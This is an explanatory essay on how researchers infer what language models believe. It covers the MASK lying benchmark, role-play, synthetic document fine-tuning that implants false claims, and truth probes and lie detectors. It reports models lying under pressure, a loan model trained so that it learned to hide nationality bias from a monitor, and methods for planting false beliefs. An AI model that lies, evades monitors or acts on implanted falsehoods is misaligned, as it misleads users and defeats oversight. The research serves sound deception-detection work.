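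In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that models often broke the rules of probability in systematic ways that resembled human mistakes. Yamin and colleagues ran a test like the one about smoking and found that their models typically made much larger errors than a statistical program trained on the true frequencies. Models that did well on the tests of decisions didn't always do well on this one. A model may therefore act quite consistently on a probability of 25% when its other probabilities imply 16%.

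The conflict may come from the way researchers collect the probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes tests with questions about future political, economic and technological events, in which models gave related probabilities either in separate conversations or together in one. Coherence is easier to achieve within one conversation because the model can see its earlier answers and adjust later ones to fit. Coherent answers there wouldn't show that the model had coherent beliefs beforehand. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that incoherent reports may mean that the beliefs conflict or that the reports don't convey them faithfully.

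Perfect coherence is a lot to expect of a model. *Are language models rational?* (2024) notes that training data is generally incoherent, so a model that captured it properly should have incoherent beliefs. Davidson's interpreter assumes only that a speaker is largely consistent, and the probabilities people assign don't add up perfectly either.

Beliefs should also change in the right way when new evidence arrives. Suppose a model gives a man a 10% chance of kidney disease, and gives his urine test an 80% chance of being positive if he has the disease and a 20% chance if he doesn't. If the test is positive, the model should use Bayes' theorem to raise his chance of disease to (0.1 × 0.8)/(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 31%. According to *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), larger and more capable pretrained models follow the theorem more closely.

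Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways of having a model take account of evidence and measured how far each result departed from the one that Bayes' theorem requires. Some methods came close to that result, while in others the model seemed to use a rule of thumb learned in training. The rules of thumb often led to better performance on the task than exact calculation did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is partly wrong, so correct reasoning from it can give worse answers.

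This is a problem for an interpreter who relies on coherence. Suppose the model gives 45% as its answer for the man's positive test, and figures like this are more accurate than the calculated 31%. The interpreter could make the model's beliefs coherent by attributing 31% to it and treating 45% as a slip. But if the model then accepts bets and recommends treatment as though the chance were 45%, she would predict its behaviour better by attributing 45% to it and doubting its statements about the urine test.

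## Can behaviour tell a belief from role-play or a trained response?

Suppose again that a model tells a doctor that a man has a 30% chance of kidney disease, then writes to the man that he is almost certainly fine. An evaluator who calls the letter a lie assumes that the model still believed the 30% figure when it wrote the letter and wanted the man to believe something else.

Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that evaluators often lack the evidence for such assumptions. The model may have learned to reassure patients as a reflex, it may be playing a cheerful doctor, or something in the second prompt may have changed what it believes. Smith and colleagues wanted examples of deception clear enough to test a lie detector on, and concluded that researchers don't yet have them.

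### How does MASK infer what a model believes?

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models lie, using about 1,500 examples. Each example concerns a claim known to be true or false, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The model first receives a *pressure prompt*, which describes a situation where the truth would be inconvenient, for example drafting a press statement for an organisation with something to hide.

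The researchers then ask about the same claim three times in neutral terms. For a yes-or-no claim, they add two indirect questions. Another language model reads every response and records which answer it gives, if any. When the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief and count a lie if the statement under pressure contradicts that belief. When the neutral answers conflict or the model answers that it doesn't know, they record "no belief" and no lie. They don't check separately for an intention to mislead, because they wrote the situations so that a false statement would mislead somebody.

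By this measure, Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%, the highest and lowest of the ten rates that Ren and colleagues list. Developers have since replaced these models. Larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often and were right more often, but they weren't more honest.

It is reasonable to take a steady answer as sincere when the model has no apparent reason to lie, but less reasonable to assume that the model keeps the same belief under the pressure prompt. Ren and colleagues tried to check their labels by removing the pressure afterwards and asking GPT-4o whether it had lied, and its replies agreed with the labels in 83.6% of cases. But an actor would also admit after the play that his lines were false, so GPT-4o's later disavowals fit role-play as well as lying.

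*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that MASK includes no neutral questions about belief for examples where the prompt itself supplies the relevant facts. The label for these examples depends on the assumption that the model believes what the prompt says about its situation.

### Reflex, role-play or a change of belief?

Some deception involves no beliefs about the victim. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play, may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. A dog that is trying to influence the owner's beliefs should give up or try something else, whereas one acting out of habit will probably keep whining.

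The hardest case for Smith and colleagues is a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring some nationalities, while a monitoring program penalised any mention of nationality in its written summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. It may have worked out how to hide its bias from the monitor, or it may just have acquired a habit of describing certain people harshly. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but think someone would have to investigate to find out.

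The same question arises about the letter to the patient. People who rate responses may prefer kind ones, so training could have taught the model to tell anxious patients they are fine. An evaluator could have the man reply that he has already seen his results and they show kidney disease. If the model keeps reassuring him, it probably isn't adjusting what it says to what he believes.

Role-play is harder to rule out because models do it readily. In one MASK example, the prompt tells the model that it is a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, where there has been a security incident. The President arrives and asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, and described itself snapping to attention and keeping adrenaline out of its expression. MASK's rules count this as a lie, but it reads much more like a scene from a thriller, where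 a character's lie is not a lie by the author.

Smith and colleagues tested whether models treat such prompts as fiction by asking several Google models whether they would be likely to encounter each one in real use. They asked the same about prompts that developers had written for actual products. The larger and newer models rated most of the MASK prompts much less plausible than the real ones, but the smaller Gemma 3 27B did not. The researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for the most likely job of each prompt's writer. It very often guessed AI safety researcher or AI engineer for the MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones.

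These results show that Gemini can recognise the scenarios as artificial when asked, but not that it had done so while answering the President, because the question may have prompted the thought. The stage directions are better evidence on that point, since Gemini wrote them before anyone had raised the subject.

A model can also give a false answer because it takes a prompt as an instruction. In another test, a user said that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help to build a biological weapon, and asked for only a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. This seems to have been a compromise between refusing and obeying rather than an attempt to deceive the user, since the explanation revealed that the answer was wrong.

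The remaining possibility is that the prompt changed the model's belief. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Gemini dropped this identity only after long questioning and strong contrary evidence, or in response to contrived prompts like those people use to get round a model's safety training. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it stopped when they said "You can stop roleplaying now". The same request almost always brought Gemini out of the characters in the MASK prompts too. Smith and colleagues conclude that telling Gemini "you are Qwen" changed what it believed about itself.

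Gemini treated "you are" and "pretend you are" prompts differently, but belief isn't the only explanation. Companies often build a product on someone else's model and rename it, so Gemini's training may have taught it to keep an assigned name when users question it. Two people who are both pretending can also differ in this way, as when an undercover police officer keeps up a false identity under questioning and an actor at a party drops his as soon as someone asks. A test in which nobody mentions identity would help. If Gemini believes that it is Qwen, it should expect Alibaba's published documents to describe it, and should consult them when it needs to know how much text it can process.

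Each explanation of the letter to the patient makes somewhat different predictions:

| Why the model says he is fine | He replies that he has seen his results | A user tells the model to stop role-playing | The model has to decide whether to order a kidney test |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is lying | It changes its story | It may keep up the lie | It orders the test, unless that would expose the lie |
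| It has a reflex | It reassures him anyway | It reassures him anyway | It probably orders the test |
| It is playing a part | It stays in character | It goes back to 30% | It depends on whether the order seems part of the story |
| Its belief has changed | It reconsiders | It still says he is fine | It doesn't order the test |

These predictions depend on assumptions about what the model wants. Smith and colleagues observe that if we know two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can usually make a good guess at the third. With animals we can start from desires, because most animals want to eat, mate, fight rivals and escape from predators. Nobody has a similar list of desires for language models. An evaluator who sees a model order the test might conclude that the model believes the man is ill, but the model would also order the test if it believed he was well and had learned to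 order tests whenever it could.

This is a larger problem than the trade-off between 30% and 10% confidence, where on both accounts the model was trying to deal sensibly with a possible disease. Here the evaluator doesn't know whether the model is trying to inform the man, comfort him, please the user or write a convincing scene. Actions would normally help, as when someone says a bridge is safe but refuses to cross it. A model that only converses offers no such evidence, because all it does is say things. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest studying models that can act through other software, though they warn that these cases also have many possible explanations.

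### Can researchers put a known belief into a model?

An evaluator could avoid guessing what a model believed if someone had put the belief there deliberately. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* is an attempt to do this. It consists of further training on invented documents that treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to teach models, among other things, that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). Their method goes roughly as follows:

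1. They write several paragraphs describing a world where the claim is true, with reasons for it and some of its consequences.
2. A language model lists kinds of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks, news stories and academic papers, and thinks of specific examples of each.
3. It writes the documents, about 40,000 of them at roughly 500 tokens each, then criticises and revises them.
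4. The researchers put the same marker at the start of every document and add 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
5. They train an existing chatbot to predict the text of all these documents, as in pretraining.

The documents contain no sample conversations, so the training never directly rewards the chatbot for telling a user to bake at 450°F. If the chatbot does so anyway, it is using something it picked up from reading, as it does when it says that Paris is in France.

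Slocum and colleagues ran most of their tests on Llama 3.3 70B, with 24 false claims in four groups. Some claims described events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others described earlier events that could have happened but didn't. The other two groups were technical falsehoods that only an expert would notice and blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

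To test whether the model used a claim as well as repeating it, the researchers gave it tasks where the claim mattered indirectly. It had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens get. They also tried to talk it out of the claim by telling it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asking it to find the mistakes in a text that relied on the claim, and having another model argue with it for four turns.

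Llama generally kept the implanted claims under all this pressure, except for some of the blatant ones. It often argued back, citing details from the invented documents. When the researchers instead put a claim in the prompt, Llama used it in related tasks about as well as it used the implanted claims, but often abandoned it when challenged. Giving the model longer to reason didn't help it find the truth. In one case, Qwen3 32B noted that 350°F was common advice and still chose 450°F.

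Success depended heavily on how plausible the claim already was. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answers accounted for around 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. The number of different documents also mattered. For one blatant falsehood, 80% of answers agreed with it when the researchers used 40,000 different documents, compared with 50% when they repeated 2,000.

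The most useful comparison here is with pretence. When Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that the claims were true, it did well on simple questions but usually gave up the claims when told to examine its own reasoning. The trained models mostly didn't, so they weren't pretending in the way a model pretends on request, though they might have learned a more stubborn pretence. Smith and colleagues make the more general point that researchers have to check whether the training worked by using the same methods they would use to test for any other belief, since they can know exactly what the documents claimed without knowing what the model came to believe.

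Another finding suggests that the training doesn't quite reproduce ordinary belief. We would expect a person who had read thousands of articles about baking to trust a culinary institute more than an anonymous author. But the training affected Llama equally whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none. An interpreter following the principle of humanity would ask what she herself would believe after reading the same documents, and here that would mislead her.

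Models also tended to mention the implanted claim when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs. Slocum and colleagues trace this to the training documents, which used words such as "surprisingly" much more often than ordinary web pages do. Someone who had always believed that cakes bake at 450°F wouldn't find it surprising. So the model may have learned both that cakes bake at 450°F and that this is surprising, when the researchers meant to teach it only the temperature.

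Training a model to pass a test of belief makes the test less informative. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to treat any claim inside a certain tag in the prompt as true. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, with each document following a tag that contained its claim. Before this training, the model often went along with a tagged claim but nearly always mentioned that the claim came from the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim and didn't mention its source. On simple questions about new claims, the share of responses counted as belief rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

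Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on tagged claims without mentioning the tag, which raised the rate on several tests. They acknowledge that this may have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag without changing what it believed, so they also looked for signs of disbelief in its activations, and found few. They measured only behaviour for claims about the model's own situation, and don't claim to have changed its beliefs about its situation.

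In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on how someone with a certain belief would react, and almost never stated the belief. They relied on the theory of Aaron Beck, the founder of cognitive therapy, that a belief such as "I am incapable" shapes what people notice, how they explain events and whether they try.

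The researchers chose six beliefs about oneself: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and their opposites. For each belief, they wrote a few hundred short reactions that someone who held it might have to everyday events, such as a late bus. At most 1.2% of the reactions contained words that named a belief. They used these reactions to train ten models of between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters. They then gave the models a questionnaire with 96 situations and six possible replies to each, and counted the reply to which a model assigned the highest probability as its choice.

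On parts of the questionnaire unlike anything in the training, models chose the reply that matched the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. Chance would give 16.7%, and the new rates were between 31% and 41%. Training on neutral replies didn't have this effect. Nor was it only a shift towards gloomy or cheerful replies, since about half of the choices with the right tone matched the trained belief exactly, compared with a third if the model had learned only the tone. ("Unlovable" was an exception, because training on it raised choices of "worthless" even more.)

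The change also spread to other tasks. Models trained on "incapable" reactions were three to six times as likely as those trained on "capable" ones to answer "I don't know" to factual questions that they could answer correctly. In these cases, "I don't know" may be better evidence of what the model believes about itself than of what it believes about the question, although an interpreter would normally take it as evidence of the latter.

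Wu and colleagues also asked the trained models about other people, including someone called Jordan who had never appeared in the training. Judgements about Jordan changed by nearly as much as judgements about the model itself. Instead of a belief about themselves, the models may therefore have learned that people in general are incapable, or just a discouraged way of reacting that doesn't amount to any particular belief. The researchers showed that the effect persists when a model takes on another role, which counts against the idea that the training taught it a single character. But a model that gives the expected reply on fewer than half of the items is a poor standard for checking other tests.

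Evaluators can't assume that either kind of training gives a model a belief, but they do know what caused the change in its behaviour, and that is of some use. They can compare the model before and after training, and compare both with a model that is pretending on request. If a test gives the same result for the trained model and the pretending one, it can't be a good test of belief. Even if the results differ, the test may be measuring something else, such as how strongly the model resists changing its answers.

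### Believing a claim and accepting it for a purpose

People often rely on claims that they don't believe. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1992) distinguished believing something from *accepting* it in a context, which means taking it for granted for a particular purpose. Someone planning a building project might accept that it will cost as much as the highest estimate, since running out of money halfway would be a disaster. If a friend offered a bet on the final cost, the same person would choose a lower figure. Bratman held that beliefs respond to evidence and don't vary with one's purpose, but that a person can reasonably accept a claim for one purpose and not for another.

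Acceptance for a particular purpose seems to fit some of the implanted claims better than belief does. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model may have accepted the law only to solve problems. Similarly, a model in a role-play accepts that it is a Secret Service agent for the length of the story.

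An evaluator can distinguish believing a claim from accepting it for a particular purpose by keeping the evidence the same and changing the purpose. For the model trained to say that a certain painkiller is safe for people with kidney disease, she could request a leaflet for the manufacturer, advice for a rival company, a prediction of a new safety trial's result and a choice of drug for a patient with kidney disease. If the model believes the claim, the claim should influence all four answers. If it has only accepted the claim for promotional purposes, the claim should appear in the leaflet but not in the prediction.

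She also needs to vary the stakes, but a believer may stop acting on a belief when the penalty for a mistake is large. Suppose acting on the claim gains one point when it is true and loses *L* points when it is false. A model that is 95% confident should act on it as long as *L* is below 0.95/0.05, or 19, by the same arithmetic as for Smolin and Wilder's bets. So a model that relies on the claim when *L* is 10 and ignores it when *L* is 30 may be equally confident both times.

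A limit that changes with the model's purpose would count against belief. If the model keeps relying on the claim up to a loss of 19 points when it advises the manufacturer, but only up to 2 points when it advises the rival, no single level of confidence in the claim explains both limits. Weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's experiments also switched at different points when equivalent decisions were worded differently, so the evaluator should check that rewording each task doesn't produce the same gap. She would also have to tell the model what the points are for and assume that it values them equally in both jobs.

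It can be hard to change a model's purpose without also changing its evidence. Slocum and colleagues told a model that it had just been trained on something false, which gave it a reason to doubt the claim, so even a sincere believer might well have become less confident. Giving up the claim after being told this therefore doesn't prove that the model had been pretending, and keeping it might only show that the model is bad at recognising what it was meant to infer.

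A model might also accept a claim for every purpose anyone can think of, including private bets and decisions about patients. No behaviour would then distinguish acceptance from belief. An interpretationist can say that such a model believes the claim, since the belief predicts everything it does. A representationalist can still ask whether some state inside the model represents the claim as false.

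### Who is the believer?

Comparing what a model says in different situations makes sense only if the same believer is speaking each time. This is rarely in doubt with people, but with a language model there are several candidates for the believer. David Chalmers proposed these candidates in 2025, and Beckmann and Butlin discuss them in *Where is the Mind?* (2026).

The believer might be the *model*, meaning the function that the network's structure and weights define. One set of weights can be used in a huge number of conversations at once, with doctors, patients and people writing thrillers. If the same believer takes part in all of them, it says many incompatible things. The believer might instead be the hardware that runs the model. But different machines can handle different parts of one conversation, so several believers could produce a single letter to a patient.

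Beckmann and Butlin favour the *virtual instance* as the believer, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. Awkwardly, this implies that a new believer takes over when a company's software switches models partway through a conversation. Chalmers responded by suggesting the *thread*, a series of virtual instances that inherit the conversation from one another. Beckmann and Butlin think their arguments still support the virtual instance in these cases.

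The believer could also be a character. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes a language model as a simulator that can produce many characters and hasn't settled on one. Some philosophers regard the characters as illusions, with no beliefs of their own. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues instead that characters are real and that we can make rational sense of what they do by treating them as having minds. If so, the Secret Service agent believes that there was an incident and lies to the President about it, even if Gemini doesn't believe any of it.

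The choice of believer affects what an evaluator should conclude from the two answers about the man's kidneys. If the believer is the model, it told the doctor one thing and the patient another, and the evaluator has to decide whether it lied or changed its belief. If each conversation has its own believer, the two may have sincerely disagreed, as two doctors might. One thought the man had a 30% chance of disease, and the other, which had never seen the first conversation, thought he was fine.

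MASK has the same difficulty, because it measures a belief with neutral questions and then compares it with a statement the model makes under pressure. If each conversation has a separate believer, MASK is comparing what one believer says with what another believes. The comparison still has some value, since both believers come from the same weights. Similarly, a doctor's opinion is some evidence of what a colleague with the same training thinks, but it is weaker evidence than the colleague's own opinion, especially if the colleague has been told something different about the case.

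An evaluator could explain away any contradiction by assigning each inconsistent statement to a new believer. Every model would then seem consistent, and she would learn nothing. She should introduce a second believer only if it helps her predict what the model will do next. Suppose that whenever the model writes to patients, it also declines to order kidney tests, turns down bets on the disease and explains symptoms in other ways. It would then be useful to say that the character who writes to patients believes they are well. But if that character writes that the man is fine and orders him a kidney test in the same conversation, a second believer doesn't help, because the conflict is within that one character.

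## Would a look inside the model settle what behaviour leaves open?

Suppose a model writes a letter telling a man that his kidneys are fine, and orders him a kidney test in the same conversation. An evaluator who can run the network can also record its activations while it writes. If she found an internal state that marked "his kidneys are fine" as false, she would have good reason to call the letter a lie.

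Researchers look for such a state with a *truth probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's activations, but not the sentence that produced them, and outputs true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to judging from a brain scan alone whether someone believes a claim they are thinking about.

### How do researchers train a truth probe?

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, started with about 3,000 simple sentences on six topics, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" and "The giant anteater is a fish". Each came with a label, true or false. Their procedure was roughly as follows:

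1. They fed the sentences to a language model one at a time.
2. They recorded the activations for the last token of each sentence at a single layer. For Llama 3 8B this was layer 12, where true and false sentences differed most, and it gave 4,096 numbers per sentence.
3. They used the labels to find a pattern in these numbers that separated the true sentences from the false ones.
4. They tested the pattern on topics they had left out of the training.

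The simplest probes are *linear*. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and classifies the sentence as true if the total is high enough. Each set of activations can be treated as a point in space, and the weights define a direction in that space. Researchers call it a *truth direction* if true sentences lie further along it than false ones.

### What would make an internal state a belief?

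A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about which sentences are true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a state should meet before anyone calls it belief-like:

- *Accuracy*: the state gets most sentences right on subjects where the model should know the answers.
- *Coherence*: the state treats "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as opposites, gives rewordings of a sentence the same verdict, and also works for sentences joined by words like "and".
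- *Uniformity*: researchers can read the state in the same way whether the subject is cities or arithmetic.
- *Use*: the model relies on the state to decide what to output.

A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, accuracy and coherence match the two parts of Davidson's principle of charity, correspondence and coherence. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, which would have been closer to Lewis. But it is much easier to check whether a sentence about Paris is true than to say which falsehoods a model trained on most of the internet should reasonably believe.

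Uniformity is more of a practical requirement. A model that represented truth differently in every subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but a method for reading its beliefs about cities wouldn't work for its beliefs about medicine.

### Why did the first probes fail on the word "not"?

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were very accurate on their own test sentences, which included "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, where guessing would give about 50%. The probes did badly even after some training on other negated sentences, so they had not been detecting whether the model took a sentence to be true.

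Marks and Tegmark had more success with linear probes trained on both ordinary and negated sentences about one topic, which also worked on other topics. Bürger and colleagues then explained the earlier failure. They found that a model's activations for a sentence are approximately

*a* = *m* + *τg* + *τps*

where *m* is the average for the topic, *τ* is 1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false, and *p* is 1 for an ordinary sentence and −1 for a negated one. The direction *g* points from false to true for every sentence. The direction *s* points from false to true for ordinary sentences and from true to false for negated ones.

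Imagine a network with only two activations, where *m* is zero, *g* affects only the first number and *s* affects only the second:

| Sentence | Activations | Sum of the two | First number alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" (true) | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| "Paris is in Italy" (false) | −1, −1 | −2 | −1 |
| "Paris is not in Italy" (true) | 1, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Paris is not in France" (false) | −1, 1 | 0 | −1 |

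A probe trained only on sentences like the first two could add the numbers and get every answer right. It would then be useless for the other two, because the numbers in each add up to zero. A probe trained on all four would learn to ignore the second number.

In Llama 3 8B, a randomly chosen true sentence lay further along the general direction than a randomly chosen false one about 98% of the time. Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in five other models. Their probe also worked on German sentences and on sentences joined by "and" or "or". It was 94% accurate at detecting lies that models told in more realistic situations.

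### How reliable are probes now?

More recent tests are less encouraging. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), including Bürger, had three models answer questions as themselves and as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *1984*. They tested eight earlier probes on the resulting 8,916 responses. They counted a false answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, so in effect they treated the default assistant as the believer.

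A probe could do well on this test just by noticing that the prompt described a flat-earther. The researchers therefore also placed the true answer and the false one after the same description of the character. Many of the probes failed, especially on this version. To find out what the probes were detecting instead of truth, the researchers designed three more tests:

- Worked examples in the prompt rewarded wrong answers, so that a false answer became more probable than a true one.
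- The prompt described a character who privately believed that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say so.
- The prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to judge "(13)", which is true but disobeys the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but obeys it.

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe, trained partly on answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three and gave the best overall results on the characters. This is promising, but the same researchers designed the probe and the tests, and they may not have thought to separate truth from other things that usually accompany it.

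In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) compared four lie detectors on 31 models. Two used activations, one used output probabilities and one read the model's written reasoning. When prompts led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also tested them on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs and say the opposite. The three detectors that used activations or probabilities did much worse on these models. The one that read the reasoning scored 0.82, where guessing scores 0.5. It had an advantage, though, because Cooney had also used written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs".

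### What can activations show that answers can't?

Internal evidence is still worth pursuing, because researchers can change an activation as well as record it, and then observe the effect.

Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules, and it learned to produce mostly legal moves. Probes could then classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the network's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that this doesn't show that the network represents the board. The activations might contain only a record of the moves, from which the probe computed the state of the board.

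To check, the researchers altered the activations to indicate a different board, without changing the list of moves. The network's predictions changed to match the new board, so it had been using the state that the probe found. The network's ordinary moves couldn't have shown this. Marks and Tegmark ran a similar test for truth. They switched the activations that seemed to mark a sentence as true or false, then checked whether the model's true-or-false answers got worse. Goldstein and Levinstein still consider it an open question whether models systematically tag sentences as true or false and use the tags to decide what to write.

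Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the more ambitious project of *propositional interpretability*, which means explaining a system through its attitudes to whole claims, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. Detecting concepts isn't enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might represent either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Detecting a claim isn't enough either, since the system might believe it, want it to be true or suppose it for the sake of argument.

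Chalmers would like researchers to build a *thought log*, a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He presents this as a version of radical interpretation in which the interpreter knows the network's structure, weights, activations and history, and relevant facts about its environment.

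Chalmers admits that no broad and reliable method yet exists for reading a model's beliefs from its internals. A standard probe tests for one claim at a time, chosen in advance, and it isn't clear how to extend probing to goals or probabilities. Feng and colleagues have made some progress by combining separate probes for names, countries and which name goes with which country. Together, these probes can show, for example, that a model represents Greg as living in Italy. Such methods are still far from able to list everything a model believes.

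### Are probes too coarse to find beliefs?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that probes are the right place to start. One worry is that researchers find whatever they decide to look for. In the Othello research, for example, classifying the squares by colour gave very different results from classifying them by whose turn it was. A probe meant to detect truth might similarly detect what experts widely believe, if the two coincide in its training sentences.

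Friedman and Duede's main worry is that a probe can't distinguish belief from similar states. A claim that a model merely accepts for some purpose could also affect its answers, turn up across many subjects and fit reasonably well with its other claims, so it could meet all of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. Friedman and Duede think we need to look at behaviour across different situations to tell acceptance from belief, or to reveal *fragmented* belief, where someone believes one thing in one situation and something else in another.

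Friedman and Duede borrow an argument that Krakauer and colleagues made about neuroscience in 2017. Nobody could discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather. A less obvious example is fish that find their way in the dark by producing an electric field. Scientists had studied how these fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly came from other fish, and that prey produced much narrower ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

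Friedman and Duede propose studying language models in the same way, by varying the instructions and prompts they receive, the tools they can use and how much of a conversation they can see. They don't object to probes as part of this research, but they think behaviour should guide it.

They are right that a verdict on an isolated sentence reveals little about belief, but researchers needn't limit probes to isolated sentences. With the model that says a certain painkiller is safe for people with kidney disease, an evaluator could record activations while it writes the manufacturer's leaflet, predicts the result of a safety trial and chooses a drug for a patient. If a good probe read "false" throughout, even as the model wrote the leaflet, that would be strong evidence that the model didn't believe the claim. But the evaluator would need a probe that works equally well in all three tasks,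 and the tests by von Klinski and colleagues show that many probes instead track the role a model is playing or its instructions.

### Whose beliefs do the labels record?

Researchers train a truth probe on sentences labelled true or false. These labels match the model's beliefs only if the model mostly believes truths about the subjects in those sentences. Researchers who read the probe's output as the model's belief have therefore already relied on the principle of charity.

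This is a reasonable assumption for sentences like "Galileo Galilei lived in Italy". A probe trained on easy sentences might then reveal a false belief about a harder one, just as the many true statements Wilson's Charles makes about Caesar allow an interpreter to identify his one mistake. But the probe's accuracy score won't show whether it can do this. Suppose a model has beliefs about 1,000 test sentences and is right about 950. A probe that read those beliefs perfectly would score only 95%, and all 50 of its apparent errors would be the model's mistakes. Another probe might score 97% by picking up information in the activations that the model doesn't use, even though it would be a worse guide to what the model believes.

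Researchers can instead base the labels partly on the model's own answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. Von Klinski and colleagues asked the ordinary assistant each question five times and kept only the questions it answered correctly. This suited their aim of testing whether probes can recover information the model clearly has. But it also means that truth and belief agree on every question in their test, so the results can't show whether a probe would track the model's belief when that belief is false.

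Labels based on the model's answers also bring back the problems of interpreting behaviour, since someone has to decide which answers are sincere. Cooney used a model's written reasoning, but Chalmers notes that such reasoning often misrepresents how a model reached its conclusion.

Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels by searching for a state that was coherent. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was also fragile, and argued that too many things besides belief are coherent. A probe that classifies every sentence and its negation oppositely would still do so if "true" and "false" were swapped throughout. Requiring "A and B" to count as true only when both parts do would rule out this swap, but not a consistent story in which Paris is in Belgium, because such a story is as coherent as the truth. Researchers therefore have to check a state against some facts to know that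 it marks what the model takes to be true of the actual world. This check is the part of charity that Davidson called correspondence.

### Which uncertainties can internal evidence reduce?

Internal evidence is most useful when two accounts of a model disagree about how it produces its answers. With it, we could easily distinguish Block's imagined machine, which looks up every reply in a table, from a network that computes its replies. Two networks that both compute their replies may also use different methods. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that learned a kind of clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. It first memorised examples, then learned to place the numbers around a circle and add them there. Other researchers have found networks that do similar sums by a different method, and correct answers alone wouldn't reveal which method a network was using.

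Looking inside a model could help test whether its answers follow the truth in the cases people have tested but follow informed opinion everywhere else. If a single mechanism produced the answers in both kinds of case, a hidden switch between truth and opinion would be much less likely. Internal evidence could also help tell a lie from a change of belief, if a probe that worked in both conversations found the same state when the model advised the doctor and when it wrote to the patient.

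It might help less with the two accounts of the model that recommends testing the seventy-year-old man, one with 30% confidence that he is ill and the other with 10% confidence and different values. If the network stored its confidence separately from its values, a researcher could try changing one without the other. But it might compute only their products, which are 2.4 for the case where he is ill and −1.4 for the case where he is healthy. Both accounts give these same products, so nothing inside the network would favour either. (This would still be worth knowing, since it would suggest that the model has no separate degree of belief to find.)

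Internal structure alone can't show what a state represents. Some text-only models store colour words in a pattern that resembles human judgements of colour similarity, with red closer to orange than to blue. But rotating the whole pattern would put different colours in each place without changing the distances between them. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that several sets of properties could share one structure, and that something else must determine which set the model represents.

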